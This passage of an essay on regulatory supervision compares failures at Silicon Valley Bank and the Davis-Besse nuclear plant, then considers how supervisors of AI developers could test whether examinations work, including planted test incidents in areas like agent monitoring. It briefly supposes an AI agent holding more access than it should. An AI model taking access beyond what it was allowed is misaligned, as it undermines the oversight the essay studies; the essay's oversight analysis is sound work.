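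Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. At the end of the year, Silicon Valley Bank's accounts showed equity of $15 billion, but at market prices its bonds had lost so much value that it owed about $3 billion more than it owned. The rules let it leave those losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold some at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

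Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr that year. In November 2021, examiners issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In 2022, they downgraded its management and began to prepare an informal enforcement agreement. They worked on the agreement for more than seven months but had not finished it when the bank failed.

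Examiners understood less than the number of their findings suggests. Tarullo writes that they focused on the bank's process for managing liquidity while its actual liquidity got worse. The published records don't show that they recognised how much the bonds could lose. When the bank's own models produced alarming results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and examiners did not respond quickly or firmly.

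Supporters of the recent banking reforms can fairly say that examiners spent too much effort on process here. But the bank also rewrote its models to remove a warning, which was a process failure and one of the clearest signs of danger. Examiners needed to ask what the weak processes implied for the bank's finances. If they had been told to ignore process, they would have had less reason to look at the models.

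Tarullo suggests that examiners' incentives explain the delay. Agency leaders cannot watch every examination, so they give staff a list of priorities. An examiner who completes the list is safe from criticism. Pursuing a concern that is not on the list takes time, and superiors may reject it. If the bank hears that they did, it will take the examiner less seriously. The examiner would also be risking a superior's immediate displeasure to guard against a bank failure that is only a remote possibility. This account rests partly on conversations with supervisors that Tarullo calls "decidedly unscientific", but it fits what happened.

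A bank will complain about an examiner who demands too much, but nobody outside the agency can see when an examiner has been too timid to ask for enough. Outsiders also cannot see the failures that examiners prevented, and reasonable decisions can look foolish after a bank has failed. The Silicon Valley Bank case therefore shows how supervision can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

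### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident even though the NRC had resident inspectors there. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

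The corrosion had gone on for years and left visible signs. Rust and boric acid repeatedly clogged the radiation monitors' filters, and staff had to keep cleaning deposits off the air coolers. Photographs from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured streaks on the reactor vessel head. Inspectors knew about several of these signs but did not connect them. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so its inspectors had little reason to suspect such serious damage.

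They also could not see the head while the reactor was running, and they relied on the operator, FirstEnergy, for much of what they knew about it. FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its employees made to the NRC about their inspections of the head. In 2004 Congress's investigative office concluded that the NRC should have identified the corrosion but had worked from inaccurate and incomplete information.

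The NRC had one more chance to find the hole in 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Its inspector general later found that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost, a conclusion the NRC's chairman rejected. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole at the time. The agency only suspected a crack, but it knew that a shutdown would be expensive.

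### What was missing

| What examiners needed | Silicon Valley Bank | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sufficient; they could see the bank's records and models | Incomplete; the head was out of sight during operation, and the operator's reports were false |
| Attention | Plentiful, but too much of it went to process | Too little went to the head and the repeated deposits |
| Judgement | They underestimated how severe the danger was | They treated related clues as separate nuisances |
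| Willingness to act | Weak; they were slow even on problems they had found | Doubtful; the NRC delayed an inspection for cracks |

Greater access would have helped most at Davis-Besse, where one look at the bare reactor head during the 2000 shutdown might have been enough to find the corrosion. It would have changed little at Silicon Valley Bank. A law that guarantees examiners access to a company therefore solves only part of the problem.

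A few reforms address the other parts. Tarullo mentions a clear procedure for escalating examiners' concerns, with named officials and deadlines for a decision, which would make it harder for a warning to be dropped without anyone having rejected it. A more ambitious suggestion is to give bank supervisors their own AI model to search financial data, confidential records and banks' communications for anomalies. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and record what they did about it. This could catch dangers missing from the priority list, provided examiners did not treat the warnings as another checklist. Tarullo accepts that the benefits are speculative.

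### What carries over to AI

The S&L study is the most relevant of these because it shows what companies did when the law had just opened new activities to them and almost nobody was supervising them. They moved into those activities faster and hid the effect on their financial safety. AI developers also move into new activities ahead of the rules. But they have no insured deposits to take risks with, so there is no basis for assuming that supervision would change their behaviour by the same amount.

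The visiting teams of 1986 had an effect within weeks at institutions they barely knew, which is encouraging for an AI supervisor with few staff. Their task was easier, though, because risky property loans appear on a balance sheet, while an AI agent with too much access may not appear in any routine report.

An AI supervisor also could not copy the method of Beyhaghi and colleagues, who tested examiners' judgement by comparing each new rating with a prediction based on thousands of earlier ratings and standard financial data. A rating of an AI developer would be almost entirely judgement, with no independent prediction to compare it with.

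Failures are too rare to fill that gap. To confirm the S&L estimate by counting failures with and without normal supervision, researchers would need about 1,300 institutions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 26% and 31%. There are only about five frontier developers. The outside evaluators who worked at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 found weaknesses that a company had missed, but nobody has measured whether either company became safer as a result.

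AI developers also change too quickly for a long study. A bank's loans may stay on its books for years, so researchers can compare the same bank before and after an examination. An AI developer may replace its main model, its monitoring and the work its agents do within months, and any of these changes could explain an improvement. Rapid change also makes delay more harmful. If examiners spent seven months on an informal agreement, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, the agreement might cover a model the developer no longer used.

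A supervisor could use planted test incidents to check whether examination works, as well as to check its ratings, if it chose at random what to examine first. For example, it could divide the work of each of five developers into eight areas, such as monitoring agents and controlling access to model weights, for a total of 40. It would examine 20 areas, picked at random, in the first half of the year and the rest in the second half. Between the two rounds, it would secretly plant two harmless test incidents in every area and record whether staff notice them.

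If staff noticed 80% of the incidents in the examined areas and 50% in the others, 40 incidents in each group would give the supervisor about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need somewhat more incidents, because those in the same area are likely to have similar results. Examining one area might also make staff more alert elsewhere in the company, which would hide part of the benefit. The supervisor could not postpone examining an area until the second half of the year if it already had reason to think that area was dangerous.
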